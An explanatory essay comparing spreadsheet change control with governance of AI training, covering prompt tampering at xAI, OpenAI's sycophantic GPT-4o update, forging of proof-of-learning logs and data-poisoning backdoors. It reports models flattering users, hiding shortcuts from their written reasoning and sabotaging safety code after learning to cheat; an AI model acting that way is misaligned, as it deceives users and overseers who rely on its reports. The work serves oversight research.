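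The spreadsheet calculated value-at-risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio might lose in a day, leaving aside the very worst days. Banks use the figure to set limits for their traders, so a lower estimate lets a trader take bigger positions. From February to April 2012 the office used a new value-at-risk model, which ran through a series of Excel spreadsheets. Staff had to copy and paste data from one to the next.

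One of the things the model needed was the relative change in hazard rates. A hazard rate is roughly the chance that a borrower will default in a given period. The designer of the model meant to take the difference between the new rate and the old one and divide it by their average. The spreadsheet divided it by their sum. Suppose a rate rises from 2 percent to 3 percent:

intended: (3 − 2) ÷ ((3 + 2) ÷ 2) = 1 ÷ 2.5 = 40 percent

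actual: (3 − 2) ÷ (3 + 2) = 1 ÷ 5 = 20 percent

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so every change came out at half its proper size. Volatility, which measures how widely the changes vary, was also halved. Value-at-risk rises with volatility, so the spreadsheet made the portfolio look safer than it was.

It is unclear how much safer the error made the portfolio look. The task force thought the error had probably muted volatility by a factor of two, but it did not know whether every instrument was affected or when the error had entered the calculation. Changes in the correlations between instruments would also have offset part of the effect. Separately, some instruments traded so rarely that the same price appeared for several days in a row, which also made the portfolio look less volatile. Inspecting the formulas would not have uncovered this problem with the inputs.

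JPMorgan had an independent reviewer, the Model Review Group, but the model's designer reported to a trader, who wrote to him on 23 January 2012 to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". The task force found some evidence that the group had hurried as a result, and thought it might have become more willing to overlook practical flaws in the model. The group discovered only after the losses that nobody had automated the spreadsheets (New Statesman, 2013).

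Another chance came on 10 April, when a spreadsheet error left a $400 million loss out of the day's value-at-risk. Staff in the investment bank, the designer and the office's own risk managers noticed the error, and someone promptly corrected it. They took it for a one-off, so nobody looked further.

This spreadsheet had a sign-off, but the error still got through. A proper test would very likely have caught it, because anyone who calculated a single row by hand would have got 40 percent where the spreadsheet had 20. The sign-off was weak because the people who wanted the model approved could pressure the people approving it. The losses came from the trades, but the faulty formula weakened one of the warnings.

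The figure was also used mainly to limit trading, so an auditor who started from the financial statements could easily have missed the spreadsheet, even though it was critical. JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), which announced the report, listed better governance of the bank's models among the remedies. The bank's board also wanted more systematic reports on model approval and more risk expertise among internal auditors.

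### What people change by hand in an AI company

People edit the training configuration, including the data mixture and the reward rules, though nobody edits model weights the way the analyst edited the invoice formula. They also edit the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company places before every user's message, and the code that runs the finished model for customers.

All of these are text, or begin as text, so a reviewer can read a change to them much as an accountant reads a formula. Software engineers already have a procedure for reviewing such changes, and it closely matches the one for the invoice spreadsheet. An engineer edits a copy of the code and submits a "pull request", a request to add the edit to the official version. The system shows exactly which lines differ and runs automatic tests. After a colleague reads and approves the change, the system merges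 it and keeps the old version. The company can also set the system to refuse any change without an approval, whereas accountants using a shared folder in 2004 had no comparable control.

The comparison is weaker for testing. The finance director could calculate the effect of the new cut-off to the dollar before anyone changed the file. An engineer who raises the share of program code in the training data from 20 to 30 percent can reasonably expect the model to program better, but can't predict by how much or what it will get worse at. Comparing the old and new versions side by side would require training the model twice, which developers usually can't afford at full size. Instead, they try changes on small models or in short runs and hope the results hold for the large one.

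Changes to a system prompt are easier to test because they need no training and take effect immediately. Before release, a developer can ask the model the same few thousand questions under the old and new prompts and compare the answers. This speed is also dangerous, because one person with the right access can change how a chatbot behaves for millions of people within minutes.

### What developers say they do

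Anthropic adopted stricter security rules when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists change management among the more than 100 controls involved. The change management measures cover the code repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure. Some changes need additional reviews, and every commit (a recorded set of edits) must carry a cryptographic signature, which makes it hard for an intruder to submit code in an engineer's name. A designated team is responsible for each critical part of the code. Anthropic also uses Claude to help review routine changes, mostly to less sensitive files, which raises questions about the independence of those reviews.

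An auditor would recognise most of this. Anthropic presented its change management as a best practice adopted from other security-conscious organisations. It has also built a pipeline that verifies signatures under the SLSA framework, and requires outside partners that host its models to have more than one person review code.

Anthropic, however, adopted these measures against supply chain attacks, in which an intruder slips malicious code into the tools or libraries a company relies on, as part of a wider effort to prevent theft of the weights. They were not aimed at honest mistakes, such as an error in a reward rule. The published list doesn't mention reward rules, data mixtures or system prompts, though Anthropic may well review those too. Anthropic also did not specify which changes need the additional reviews. Its plans for further work included "resolving and reducing exceptions and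 bypasses to our controls", so some controls could still be bypassed in May 2025.

OpenAI has put a control at a later point. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a review that a model must pass before it moves from research to staff use, and from there to release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, with evidence, that a model is safe enough for the next step. The reviewers sign off the finished model instead of each change that went into it, so they see the combined effect of all the changes. But by then the company has paid for the training and wants to use the result, and the reviewers may come under the sort of pressure that JPMorgan's did. If they find a fault, they still have to work out which of many changes caused it.

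Other companies have published less that bears on training. Years ago, Google described how its servers check, before running a program, that someone other than the author has reviewed the code. This is a strong control on code, but the description covers software in general. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 called for senior managers to approve a model for release after a risk review, but did not describe how engineers get changes to training approved. xAI publishes the system prompts of its chatbot, Grok, for reasons discussed below. None of these companies, nor Anthropic or OpenAI, appears to have published its procedure for approving changes to a reward rule or data mixture, or figures on how often reviewers reject them.

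### An unauthorised prompt at xAI

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked it about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said the next day that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company already had a review process for prompt changes, but whoever made the edit bypassed it.

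xAI's prompt change repeated Fannie Mae's failure, with a prompt in place of a formula. The change had no independent sign-off, and there is no evidence of a request or a test either. An independent reviewer would almost certainly have stopped it, because its purpose was obvious from the plain English instruction. xAI had a rule requiring review but no system to block unreviewed prompts from going into service.

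It was also the second such case in three months. In February 2025 users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had added it without asking. xAI removed the instruction but evidently did not fix the weakness that had let one person add it. JPMorgan's staff had handled their error of 10 April in much the same way.

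After the May incident xAI promised extra checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. It also began to publish the prompts, which lets outsiders compare versions. Even so, in July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages, some praising Hitler, over about 16 hours. xAI traced this to an update in the code that feeds the chatbot, which had unexpectedly brought back discarded instructions. It did not call the update unauthorised, so a reviewer may have approved it. Someone who read only the new lines of code could easily have missed that they would revive old text from elsewhere. A test of the chatbot's actual answers would have been much more likely to reveal the problem.

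### An approved update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's failure in April 2025 was different because the company followed its process. On 25 April it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong or in distress. OpenAI started to withdraw the update on 28 April, and on 2 May it published an account of what had happened, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

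The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of user feedback. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI came to believe that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Some made-up numbers show how little it can take. Say the main reward gives an honest answer 0.9 and a flattering one 0.7, while users' clicks give the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 1.0. If the clicks count for 20 percent of the total, honesty wins:

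honest: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

flattering: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.76

If they count for 30 percent, flattery wins:

honest: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78

flattering: 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.79

The only difference in the configuration file might be a 2 changed to a 3. A reviewer would see the edit immediately and have no particular reason to object to it.

OpenAI tested the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, though it flattered them. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand felt it was slightly off. OpenAI weighed their concerns against the good results and launched the update, which it later described as "the wrong call".

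The test was incomplete, and the sign-off failed because the people who gave it preferred a measurement to a complaint they could not quantify. Another signer looking at the same numbers would probably have made no difference. A reviewer who could stop a launch on the testers' word alone might have caught the fault. OpenAI later moved in that direction by committing to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even if it could not measure them well. The last step of the procedure did work, because OpenAI had kept the previous version and switched back to it in about a day.

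### A penalty in the wrong place at Google

Google's case is the most awkward for change control because the obvious test would have given a good result. AI models that reason in writing before they answer sometimes take shortcuts, such as passing a test without doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a Google training run with a penalty for taking shortcuts. The penalty also accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

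The shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share it took without mentioning them more than tripled, from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. The model had partly learned to omit shortcuts from its reasoning, which leaves people who read that reasoning worse off than before. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

A reviewer asked whether to penalise shortcuts would rightly have said yes. The fault was in where the penalty applied, much as JPMorgan's designer had the right formula in mind but the spreadsheet contained a different one. To catch the fault, the reviewer would have had to check which parts of the model's output the penalty covered. A reviewer can do this before training starts, for example by running the rule on a few hundred saved answers and printing the exact text it scores. This takes very little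 compute compared with a training run, and is like working out one row of a spreadsheet by hand.

A reviewer who waited for the results instead would have seen the shortcuts the model openly discussed drop by 61 percent, and might well have signed off. The harm was found only because someone thought to also measure the shortcuts the model took without mentioning them.

### Adapting the procedure to training

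Almost all of spreadsheet change control applies to system prompts and ordinary code. It should work better there than it did for spreadsheets, because software can block an unapproved change, while finance departments had to rely on good habits. Developers therefore have no technical excuse for letting one employee change a live prompt without a second person's approval.

Reward rules and data mixtures need more than a signature, since a reviewer can approve the text of a change without knowing what it will do. The most useful practice to borrow may be forecasting the effect of a change, as the finance director did with the $600,000. Before the run, an engineer could write down what the change should improve, by roughly how much, and what it should leave alone. This forecast will be far less exact than an accountant's, but the reviewer can still compare the results with it. If the forecast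 for the new GPT-4o reward had included "no more flattery than before", somebody would have had to measure flattery. A forecast only helps with side effects that someone has thought of, so reviewers would also need people like OpenAI's expert testers, who try the model without a checklist.

Researchers at a large developer constantly try new settings, and most of these experiments come to nothing. Requiring full approval for each would slow the work badly, and reviewers would soon approve changes without reading them. PricewaterhouseCoopers let companies match the control to the spreadsheet, and the same approach makes sense here. A throwaway experiment on a small model needs very little control, but a change to a run that will produce a model for staff or customers needs the whole procedure. The risky moment is when a researcher's experiment succeeds and the company moves it into the main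 run. The review has to happen then and cover the whole experiment, including parts written quickly that nobody expected to keep. JPMorgan's copy-and-paste spreadsheets went into daily use without anyone completing such a review.

The case for checking changes beforehand is also stronger for AI developers than it was for accountants. Fannie Mae could correct its formula and publish new figures within days. A developer that finds a bad reward rule after training can correct the rule just as quickly, but the weights will still carry what the model learned from it. The developer then has to retrain from an earlier checkpoint, or train the model further and hope that this removes the fault.

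## Keeping a change log when training makes the changes

If the company with the invoice spreadsheet had kept a full change log, each row that the analyst edited would have produced an entry like this:

- Cell: D4
- Old content: =IF(C4>90, B4*0.02, 0)
- New content: =IF(C4>60, B4*0.02, 0)
- Author: the analyst's user name
- Time: 3 March, 10:42
- Reason: the finance director's request to count invoices from day 61

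A reviewer can judge this edit from the entry alone, and anyone can undo it by copying the old formula back. The log would also have shown which row the analyst missed, because that row would have had no entry.

### Change logs in law and in practice

The clearest legal duty to keep such a log came from drug regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had a rule on electronic records, 21 CFR 11.10(e), since August 1997. The rule, which appears in eCFR's *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems*, requires "secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails" of every action that creates, modifies or deletes a record. A change must not hide what the record showed before. The company must keep the log for at least as long as the record and let the FDA inspect and copy it.

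The rule does not ask for a reason, but later FDA guidance does. *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) defines an audit trail as a record that allows "reconstruction of the course of events". For example, the log for a laboratory instrument that measures what a drug sample contains should show who ran the test, when, with what settings, and whether anyone reprocessed the result. If someone did, the company should document why. Without a reason, an inspector can't tell whether a chemist made a justified correction or adjusted the settings until a bad batch passed.

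Enforcement was weaker than the rule's wording. Companies complained about the cost, and FDA announced in *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (2003) that it did not intend to enforce the audit-trail requirement while it reconsidered the rule. Other FDA rules on documenting dates and preserving earlier entries still applied. The 2018 guidance still described the reconsideration as pending. In *What 21 CFR Part 11 §11.10(e) Actually Requires of an Audit Trail*, a post on a pharmaceutical engineering society's blog, Buta called the clause one of the most under-implemented in the field.

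Accountants had less guidance on change logs. PricewaterhouseCoopers left them out of the list of spreadsheet controls it published ten months after the FDA's 2003 announcement. In a Microsoft paper, *Strategies for Addressing Spreadsheet Compliance Challenges*, Weber (2007) recommended that the documentation of a critical spreadsheet include a log of who made each change and how it affected the file. Microsoft's own document server, SharePoint 2007, recorded that someone had opened, modified or deleted a spreadsheet, but had no built-in way to show what had changed inside it.

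Specialist software could keep a change log. Saadat (2008), in *Managing Critical Spreadsheets in a Compliant Environment*, described tools that recorded changes to data, formulas and macros and alerted people by email. Saadat, who ran a company in the business of such software, wrote that auditors' guidance required a cell-level history. Some auditors may have asked their clients for one, but the PricewaterhouseCoopers list did not include that requirement.

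Spreadsheet programs also had their own change log, but it was easy to lose. Nash, Smith and Adler (2008), in *Audit and change analysis of spreadsheets*, found that recording was optional in every program they knew and typically had a time limit. A user with enough time and skill could make a malicious change and then delete the evidence. Their solution was to keep the file on a server and let people edit it only through a program running there. *TellTable Spreadsheet Audit* (2008) describes a working version, with the command for turning off recording removed from the menu.

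According to *Documenting Spreadsheets* (2008), Excel's built-in change log worked only in shared workbooks, where nobody could view or edit macros. In that paper's example, documenting a sum of 12 rows took a table of 17 rows by 11 columns. Today's version is much easier to use. According to Microsoft's *Show changes made in a workbook*, it lists who changed which cell, when, and what the cell held before, but it goes back only 365 days. A formula changed in early January 2026 will drop off the list in early January 2027, when auditors may still be working on the 2026 accounts.

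### Two weights and two examples

A gradient update also replaces each weight's old value with a new one, so a developer could in principle log training the same way. The log would be of little use, as a model with only two weights can show.

The model multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results:

y = w1 × x1 + w2 × x2

The weights start at w1 = 0.5 and w2 = −0.2. The measured error is half the squared difference between y and the target, the answer the model should have given. With this measure, the gradient for each weight is (y − target) multiplied by that weight's input. The update rule is the one given earlier, here with a learning rate of 0.1:

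new weights = old weights − 0.1 × gradient

The two training examples are A, with inputs (1, 2) and a target of 1, and B, with inputs (1, −1) and a target of 0. The table shows the result of training on them in each order.

| Order | Example | y | y − target | Gradient | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | A | 0.1 | −0.9 | (−0.9, −1.8) | (0.59, −0.02) |
| | B | 0.61 | 0.61 | (0.61, −0.61) | (0.529, 0.041) |
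| B, then A | B | 0.7 | 0.7 | (0.7, −0.7) | (0.43, −0.13) |
| | A | 0.17 | −0.83 | (−0.83, −1.66) | (0.513, 0.036) |

Training on each example changes both weights, so neither weight stores "what the model learned from A". The final weights also depend on the order of the examples, because the second update starts from weights that the first has already changed. A log would show that w2 went from −0.2 to −0.02 to 0.041, but not whether 0.041 is a good value. The FDA points out in its 2018 guidance that the number 23 means nothing without context such as the unit "mg", but a weight has no unit to add.

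Undoing a change is also harder. Suppose the developer trained on A and then B, and discovers that A was faulty. The log records that A raised the weights by 0.09 and 0.18. Subtracting those amounts from the final weights gives (0.439, −0.139), but a model trained on B alone would have ended at (0.43, −0.13). Training computed B's update from weights that A had already changed, so part of A's effect remains in that update. The difference is small after two updates and can grow over many thousands. To remove A properly, the developer has to return to a checkpoint from before A and retrain from there.

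Such a log would be too large anyway. Recording every new value for the imaginary trillion-weight model would take 2 terabytes per update, so a run of 500,000 updates would produce a million terabytes of data that nobody could read.

### What a developer can log instead

The useful log covers what went into the updates. Anyone who knows the starting weights, the examples, their order and the learning rate can work out every number in the table above. For a real training run, the list that Tan and colleagues drew up for build records already covers much of this, such as the code version, software, learning rate schedule, random seeds and type of chip. On top of those, the log needs at least:

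- the data, identified by hashes, and the order in which the program used it;
- the name of whoever approved the training configuration;
- the number of chips and how the program divided the work between them;
- the checkpoints, with their hashes and times;
- every intervention during the run, with its author and reason.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) has a similar but shorter list. For each run, the developer publishes short fingerprints of the dataset, the starting weights and the settings, and also publishes the seed if the data selection is public. An outsider can later check that nobody swapped any of these, even if the data stays secret.

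This log is small enough to keep. Fifteen trillion tokens of training text take up about 60 terabytes at four bytes each, and if a random seed fixes their order, recording the seed takes only a few more bytes. In reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from scores on its own answers, the model writes much of its training data during the run, so a list of source files would not include it. The developer has to save the answers and their scores as well, or nobody can reconstruct that part of the run.

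Interventions are the entries most like those in a spreadsheet log, because a person makes them for a reason. They are common in large runs. When Meta trained its 175-billion-parameter model OPT in 2021 and 2022, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts in two months. When the measured error rose sharply, engineers lowered the learning rate and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. Meta published the team's logbook, which shows how many such decisions one run can involve. The original configuration file does not record these changes, so anyone relying on it alone would get the model's history wrong.

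The log also needs protection from the people whose changes it records, as Nash and colleagues found with spreadsheets. This is easier for AI developers because the training program can send each entry to a separate store as soon as it is created. If every entry includes a hash of the previous one, a later edit to an entry will no longer match the hash stored in the next. But the program can only log what passes through it. If a researcher edits a data file before the run starts, the entry will look normal and contain the hash of the edited file.

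### Why a second run gives different weights

The natural way to check such a log is to repeat the steps it records and compare the resulting weights. The weights would match exactly in the two-weight example, but in a large run they usually don't, even if the log is complete and accurate.

The cause is the rounding mentioned earlier, which depends on the order in which thousands of chips add their numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits but have the same problem.

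Each update starts from the weights left by the last one, so the differences accumulate. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) measured this on image classifiers. Repeating one update at a time from the saved weights produced negligible error, but repeating a whole training run produced a large error, even with the same starting weights and data order.

Software can force a fixed order of addition, but usually only for one set of machines. Gensyn's *OPEN-1B* (2026) went further by fixing the order of the arithmetic inside each chip, the batches of data and the messages between chips. Anyone can replay any step of that run on one ordinary machine and compare the result with the published record. Gensyn released the dataset, the code and every intermediate checkpoint along with the model. A developer that keeps its weights and data secret could use the same technique internally, but only people with access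 to both could run the check.

### Replaying part of a run

Since short stretches reproduce well and whole runs don't, an auditor can check a training log in pieces. The 2021 method, also called proof-of-learning, works like this:

1. During training, the developer saves checkpoints and records which examples it used between them.
2. For each epoch, or pass through the data, the verifier selects the stretches in which the weights moved furthest.
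3. The verifier loads the checkpoint at the start of a stretch, repeats the recorded updates, and compares the result with the checkpoint at the end.
4. The stretch passes if the difference is small enough to be due to rounding.

Replaying the log resembles what an auditor does with a sample of spreadsheets, and it catches careless lies. If a developer trained on B and then A but logged the reverse order, the replay would end at (0.529, 0.041), while the saved checkpoint would be at (0.513, 0.036).

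Replaying the log is weaker against a careful liar, who could invent an example C with inputs (0.29, 2.41) and a target of 0.663. Starting from weights (0.5, −0.2), the model outputs −0.337, which is exactly 1 below the target, so one update on C moves the weights to (0.529, 0.041). These are the same weights that training on A and then B produced. A log that lists only C would therefore pass the replay, even though the model was never trained on C.

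*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) extended this trick to neural networks. The attacker starts with the finished weights, invents a series of checkpoints leading to them, and slightly alters ordinary training examples until they appear to produce each step. Faking the log takes much less computation than training the model.

*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) identified another weak point in the method, which relies on a few updates to represent all the others. A forger who knows that the verifier picks the largest updates can compute those honestly and fabricate the rest.

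A later scheme, proof-of-training-data, was meant to close these gaps. The developer commits to the starting weights and the order of the data, which leaves less room to invent a training history afterwards. The verifier also looks for suspicious jumps in the error or in the size of the weight changes, as *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) describes, and tests whether each checkpoint does unusually well on the data it was supposedly just trained on. These checks make forgery harder, but the scheme's designers had tested it against only one attack at a time, as *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) noted, and a forger could combine several.

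Random sampling is a better defence than picking the largest updates. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, had the developer commit to its checkpoints at the end of each epoch, by publishing one hash that covers all of them. Only then does a random draw decide which stretches the verifier will repeat. If someone has fabricated a share s of the stretches and the verifier checks k of them, the chance of catching at least one is at least:

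1 − (1 − s)^k

If a tenth of the run is fabricated, 44 checks have a 1 − 0.9^44, or about 99 percent, chance of finding at least one fabricated stretch. If the run has 1,000 equal stretches, replaying 44 of them takes 4.4 percent of the compute used for the original training. But if only one stretch in 1,000 is false, 44 checks have about a 4 percent chance of finding it. The method is good at exposing people who didn't do the training they claim, but it usually misses a brief, deliberate departure from an otherwise honest run.

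Nguyen and colleagues also tried a check that needs less computation, using statistics that the developer records at each update, such as the size of the gradient. It caught strong tampering with the gradients, but not made-up runs that copied statistics from real training. In total, verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as one retraining, mainly because the verifier trained a complete model for comparison. It also wrongly rejected up to 4.4 percent of honest runs. The models had 100,000 to 500,000 weights, so the imaginary trillion-weight model is at least two million times larger. Nobody is likely to train a second frontier model for comparison, so only the replays have a realistic chance of scaling up.

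Work on larger models is more encouraging. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) combined quick fingerprints of a model's behaviour with occasional replays, and tested the method on language models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. The method added little overhead to training. It also gives a verifier an exact answer on whether a particular document was in the training data, which would be very useful to a developer that has just learned of a poisoned source.

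Other researchers want to avoid replays by using zero-knowledge proofs, a kind of cryptography that can prove a calculation is correct without revealing the data in it. This would suit companies that will not show their data to an auditor. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which proposes sealed records and selective replays for outsourced fine-tuning, points out that a proof covers only the rules written into it, so any step left out of those rules remains unchecked.

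All of these methods were designed for a verifier who doesn't trust the trainer. A frontier developer could also replay its own training to check whether an insider or an intruder had secretly added unlogged data. This would be easier than an outside check because the developer already has the data and the chips. No frontier developer appears to have reported doing it.

### Accurate logs that mislead

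Replaying a training run can at best show that the logged data and settings produced the weights, not whether the data was harmless. Three results published in 2025 suggest that a person reading an accurate log might well misjudge that.

The simplest problem is finding the bad entry. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a study of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every model size, about 250 planted documents were enough to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in the prompt, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Many people had assumed an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data.

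For the largest model, those documents made up about 0.00016 percent of the training text. Its 260 billion tokens would come to 260 million documents if the average document had 1,000 tokens. The log would correctly list all 250 of those documents, but a reviewer who read 10,000 documents at random would have only about a 1 percent chance of seeing one of them.

Gibberish is a mild fault, and the experiments did not establish whether so few documents could cause a worse one in a much larger model, or whether the fault would survive later safety training. The log would be more useful once someone had noticed the fault, because a developer who knew the phrase could search the recorded data for it and identify which models had trained on those documents.

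Subliminal learning is stranger, because reading every training document would not reveal it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered the lists to leave only numbers, then trained a second copy of the original model on them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent afterwards. The team repeated the experiment with number lists from a model that had learned to give harmful answers, and removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The model trained on these lists still gave harmful answers to almost 10 percent of a set of neutral questions, compared with less than 1 percent for models trained on numbers from ordinary models.

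The two-weight example gives some idea of how this can happen. Every training example moves all the weights, including those that affect answers on other subjects. If the student and teacher started from the same weights, learning to imitate the teacher's numbers makes the student more like the teacher in general. The effect mostly vanished when the student and teacher came from different base models.

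Because of that limit, the log should record which model, and which version of it, wrote each synthetic dataset. Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written. The numbers in a data file may look harmless, but a reviewer who knows which model wrote them, and that the student shares its base model, has a reason to test that teacher.

In the third case, the training data shows the fault but not its consequences. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. Anyone who read the data would have expected the model to write insecure code. It did, but it also gave bad answers on subjects unrelated to code, such as recommending that AI enslave humanity. It gave such answers about 20 percent of the time on a set of chosen questions, while the original GPT-4o never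 did. The team called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published the work in January 2026.

In one control experiment, the team kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a computer security class. The model trained on this version did not become generally misaligned. The two datasets contained the same answers but differed in the apparent reason for them. A log that described both as "6,000 examples of insecure code" would have been accurate but would not have distinguished them.

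In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found something similar under more realistic conditions. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on tests, then had it practise on real coding tasks from the company's own training. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave elsewhere. In one test it tried to sabotage the code of a safety research project 12 percent of the time. When the researchers told the model in the coding task instructions that cheating was acceptable there, it still cheated but mostly did not misbehave elsewhere. The configurations of the two runs could differ by a single sentence, and few reviewers would guess that the permissive version was safer.

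These experiments mean that a developer can't approve a model based on its log alone. The developer also has to test the model, or try to work out from the weights what the model has learned. The experiments deliberately set up the conditions for a fault, so they don't show how often ordinary training goes wrong in this way.

### Plans for central records

Appendix 4.4 of the EU's Code of Practice includes a check of this kind among its measures against insider threats. The AI Office asks developers to check training data "for indications of tampering" to reduce the risk of sabotage, including sabotage by AI models. The appendix does not specify a method or how much of the data to check. A developer could satisfy its plain wording by searching for edited files or unexplained hashes. That search would miss both the numbers generated by the teacher model that favored owls and 250 documents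 that someone had planted on the web before the developer collected them.

The most ambitious published plan is Anthropic's. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) sets a goal of "eyes on everything" by 1 January 2027. Anthropic would keep central records of all its critical AI development activities, and AI systems would check them for security threats and worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that these systems would also look for training processes or data that conflict with the constitution, Anthropic's public statement of how its model Claude should behave.

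The goal was still open when Anthropic updated the roadmap on 19 October 2026. The company has not said publicly which activities count as critical, how long it would keep the records or who could alter them. Whether the records amount to a change log in the FDA's sense depends on who could alter them. Roadmap goals are not firm commitments under the policy, although Anthropic has promised to grade its progress openly. Even so, the plan is broader than anything PricewaterhouseCoopers proposed for spreadsheets. No other frontier developer appears to have published a similar goal with a date.

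Anthropic has already tried a smaller version of the reading. It checked a representative sample of the data and rewards from post-training (the later stages that shape a model's behaviour) for serious conflicts with the constitution that Claude could detect. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the process found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, so the company stopped running it routinely. A recent repeat on a sample of training data again found nothing.

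That is mildly reassuring about obvious faults, such as a reward rule that plainly favours dishonesty. It is much weaker evidence about the faults in the 2025 experiments, because a sample would probably miss a few hundred planted documents, and a reader checking a list of numbers for conflicts with the constitution would find none.

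## Access control: who may read, copy or alter the file

Access control is meant to prevent misuse of a file, which a change log reveals only afterwards. PricewaterhouseCoopers advised companies to keep important spreadsheets on a central server and to let each person create, read, update or delete files there only as their job required. For example, the analyst who maintains the invoice spreadsheet might have all four rights in the working folder but only be able to add new files to the approved folder. The finance director and the rest of the team might have read-only access to both folders.

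Servers enforce such rules reliably, but the lists of who has which rights go out of date. People change jobs, and nobody complains about having access they no longer need. Companies therefore reviewed the lists periodically, often every quarter. IT staff printed the names of everyone who could open a folder, and the spreadsheet's owner crossed out those who shouldn't have access. An auditor could test this by checking whether anyone on the personnel department's list of recent leavers could still open the folder.

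### Weak passwords and locked cells

Some of the protection inside the files was very weak. In Excel, an owner can lock cells and set a password for unlocking them. Up to the 2010 version, Excel stored only a short code calculated from the password, with 32,768 possible values. Any password that produced the same code would unlock the sheet, so a free macro could find one within minutes. Later versions store the password more safely, but the current file format is a bundle of text files, and anyone who unpacks it can delete the line that turns on the protection. Microsoft warns that worksheet protection is not meant as a security feature.

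A password for opening the file is stronger because Excel then encrypts the contents. In 2004 the usual setting was a 40-bit key, which has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A computer testing a million keys a second would have tried them all in 13 days. Excel 2007 introduced a much longer key, but that helps little if a team shares one password and doesn't change it when somebody leaves.

Locked cells were useful because they kept analysts from typing over formulas by accident, but they would not have stopped John Rusnak, who doctored the data before his bank used it.

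None of these measures prevents copying. Anyone who could read a spreadsheet could save it to a laptop, and accounting staff often did. The copies caused confusion over versions, but those held by a company's own accountants rarely led to large losses.

### Why permission to read is different for weights

The main danger with model weights is unauthorized copying. A finance department can let fifty people read a spreadsheet as long as only two can alter it. If an AI developer let fifty people read its weights, any of them could steal the model, and so could a hacker who gained access to one of their accounts.

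The developer can't lock the file away, because every server that answers customers must keep the weights in memory. A popular model runs on thousands of chips in many data centres, some of which belong to other companies. Researchers also need access to test the model, train it further and find out why a run went wrong.

However, most of these people need to run the model, not read its weights. Running the model is a fifth right, which matters much less for spreadsheets because someone who can use a spreadsheet can normally see its formulas too. An AI company's customers get answers from the model without access to its weights, and most staff can work the same way. In October 2024, Anthropic's plans for stricter security included research tools "without direct access to model weights" and fake weights planted as bait to expose anyone who tried to open them (Anthropic, 2026).

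A theft of model weights is also harder to put right. A leaked spreadsheet of unpublished results loses most of its value to an outsider once the company publishes them. Stolen weights remain useful until better models are easy to get, which may take a year or more. The developer can cancel the thief's password, but the copy will still work on any suitable machine.

### Anthropic's two-party control

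Anthropic introduced two-party control of its weights as part of the stricter rules it adopted for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, which it calls the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard. Two-party control means that nobody can open the weights without a second person's approval at the time. Anthropic described the main steps, which might work like this for an engineer investigating a damaged checkpoint:

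1. The engineer asks for access and confirms the request with a physical security key, a small device that proves its holder is present. A hacker who has only stolen the engineer's password gets no further.
2. The engineer writes down why the access is necessary.
3. A second person reads the request and approves or refuses it.
4. If the answer is yes, the engineer gets access for a limited period, after which the system withdraws it automatically.

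Anthropic's system removes much of the need for periodic reviews because access expires unless somebody renews it. In the finance department, a manager approved an analyst's access once, and the analyst kept it until somebody remembered to remove it. Expiry also leaves fewer people with access at any moment, which makes unusual activity easier to spot.

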